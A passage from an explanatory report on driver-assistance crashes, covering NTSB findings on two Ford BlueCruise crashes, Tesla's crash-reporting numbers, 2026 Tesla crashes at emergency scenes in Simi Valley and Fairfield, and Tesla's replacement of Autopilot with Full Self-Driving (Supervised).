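| Time | 8:40 a.m. | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 31 mph | 75 mph | 72 mph, in a 45 mph work zone |
| Stationary vehicle | Fire truck | Honda CR-V | Hyundai Elantra, with a Toyota Prius ahead of it |
| Clear view of it | 3 to 4 seconds after the lead vehicle moved | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, if no traffic was in the way |
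| Car detected it | 0.49 seconds before impact | Not recorded | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| Braking by car or driver | None | None | None |

The Philadelphia car was eight model years newer than the Tesla and traveling more than twice as fast, but it detected the Elantra almost exactly as late as the Tesla had detected the fire truck. Its camera never identified a threat. The combined camera and radar data indicated a stationary vehicle, probably from the radar alone, but with too little confidence for AEB to brake. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB could not determine whether the driver received it.

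One reason for such failures was that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning ones the sensors had never detected in motion, when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that it made this trade-off, which is common with radar, to avoid braking for false alarms. Ford's owner's manual did not mention the rule, whereas Tesla's had warned that TACC might not brake for stationary vehicles.

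Ford's rule would not have applied at the speed of the Culver City crash, so the car could have slowed for a parked truck if its sensors had detected the truck with enough confidence. The Ford crashes are therefore better evidence about highway speeds than about slow traffic. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to brake at high speed at night for a stationary vehicle.

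The NTSB considered whether either crash was a cut-out, in which a vehicle ahead hides a stopped car until it changes lanes. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet swerved around the Honda before the Ford hit it. The Chevrolet's driver estimated that she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB ruled out a cut-out because the Ford had not been right behind the Chevrolet. In Philadelphia, a Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped cars just ahead of the Ford. Two seconds before the impact, the Ford detected a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, already in the next lane. The Ford had recorded nothing earlier, so the NTSB could not determine how long the Genesis had blocked the view.

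Both drivers had also stopped supervising. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. BlueCruise's camera detected him looking away, and the system warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash, two more warnings than the Culver City driver received in the last minutes before his. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19, about twice the legal limit, and was probably holding a phone. Ford's monitoring was stricter than the Culver City car's because it used a camera and a five-second limit, but it also failed to keep these drivers engaged.

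The NTSB went further in assigning causes than it had in 2019, when its Culver City finding did not mention the Tesla's late detection. For San Antonio, it named the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause, and the failure of the car's automation, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it named Ford's failure to connect its speed-limit system properly to BlueCruise, which had let the driver go 27 mph over the limit. It did not cite the late detection there, even though the evidence for it was better than in San Antonio.

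Ford spokesperson Amy Mast, quoted by ArcaMax, instead emphasized that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". NHTSA reasoned similarly when it cleared Autopilot in 2017, but the absence of defects doesn't address the agency's later argument about foreseeable misuse. Ford also told Shepardson that it would seriously consider the recommendations. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

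### Why crash counts don't settle the comparison

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers reported 99 and 60, and Ford reported 35.

Much of this difference comes from Tesla's wireless crash reporting, which produced 83% of its reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB called. Ford and other companies have probably never heard of many minor crashes, given that Ford took this long to learn of two fatal ones.

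Even without the crashes that Tesla learned of from its cars, it would still have about 415, four times as many as any other company. Tesla would have learned of some of the excluded crashes in other ways, so leaving them all out probably lowers its count too much. But the remaining gap doesn't prove that Autopilot was more dangerous, because Tesla had many cars with the system and their owners may have used it more. More than half of new cars from the other major manufacturers now have the equipment for Level 2 driving, but nobody has published how many miles they cover with it on. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

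NHTSA found that Tesla's checks on drivers were unusually weak before the recall, but the Ford crashes show that a system with stronger checks can fail in much the same way.

### The 2026 crashes in Simi Valley and Fairfield

Teslas were still hitting emergency crews in autumn 2026, although the role of driver assistance is uncertain in both crashes described here.

At 2:25 a.m. on 27 September, California Highway Patrol officers were investigating a head-on collision on Highway 118 in Simi Valley, northwest of Los Angeles, where a Ford driven the wrong way had hit a Honda. A Tesla Model 3 then drove through the flares, hit a firefighter working at the scene, and stopped only when it ran into a fire truck. FireRescue1's *Tesla driver crashes into emergency scene, seriously injuring Calif. firefighter* (2026) gives the same outline. Police arrested the Tesla's 30-year-old driver on suspicion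 of drunk driving causing injury.

星島日報 reported that the authorities had not said whether Autopilot was on. Drunk driving alone is enough to explain the crash. As officers were finishing their work, another car drove into the same scene, and they arrested its 64-year-old driver for drunk driving too. Reports do not connect that car with any driver-assistance system. A Tesla crash at an emergency scene is not in itself evidence against Tesla's software.

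The other crash happened shortly before midnight on 13 October, on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, between San Francisco and Sacramento. The highway patrol had closed several lanes after a fatal collision. Its dashcam video shows a Tesla speeding past flares and cones and into the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers standing behind the car ran clear, but the two inside were seriously injured and spent the night in the hospital, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

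The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, was sober. He told officers that he had been asleep and that the car was using Full Self-Driving. Viviani (2026) reported in *Dashcam* that the highway patrol released the video hoping to warn drivers who take chances with such systems. If the driver's account is right, the system kept driving while he slept and failed to respond to a closed lane with a police car in it.

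But his account needs checking against the car's data. In June 2026, a Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her house. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A driver may blame the software to protect himself, or may not know what the car was doing. The Culver City driver said that Autopilot was on, and the logs confirmed it. No such confirmation was public for Fairfield in the days after the crash.

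### The end of Autopilot as a product

In early 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. New buyers get TACC as standard and have to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) if they also want the car to steer. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after experts and regulators complained that the old name was misleading. Cars already on the road kept Autopilot, so the recall still matters to their owners.

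The replacement is also a Level 2 system, so the problem that the NTSB identified in Culver City remains even though Tesla dropped the disputed Autopilot name. The new system does more of the driving than Autopilot did, including on city streets, which may make it harder to supervise.

It also moved that problem outside the recall query, because NHTSA had excluded Full Self-Driving from the systems it asked Tesla about in 2024. The agency is investigating Full Self-Driving separately. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into 58 incidents in which Teslas using the software reportedly broke traffic laws. In 2026 it upgraded another inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. That inquiry covers crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over. Condon also counted 46 special NHTSA investigations over the past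 decade into individual crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.
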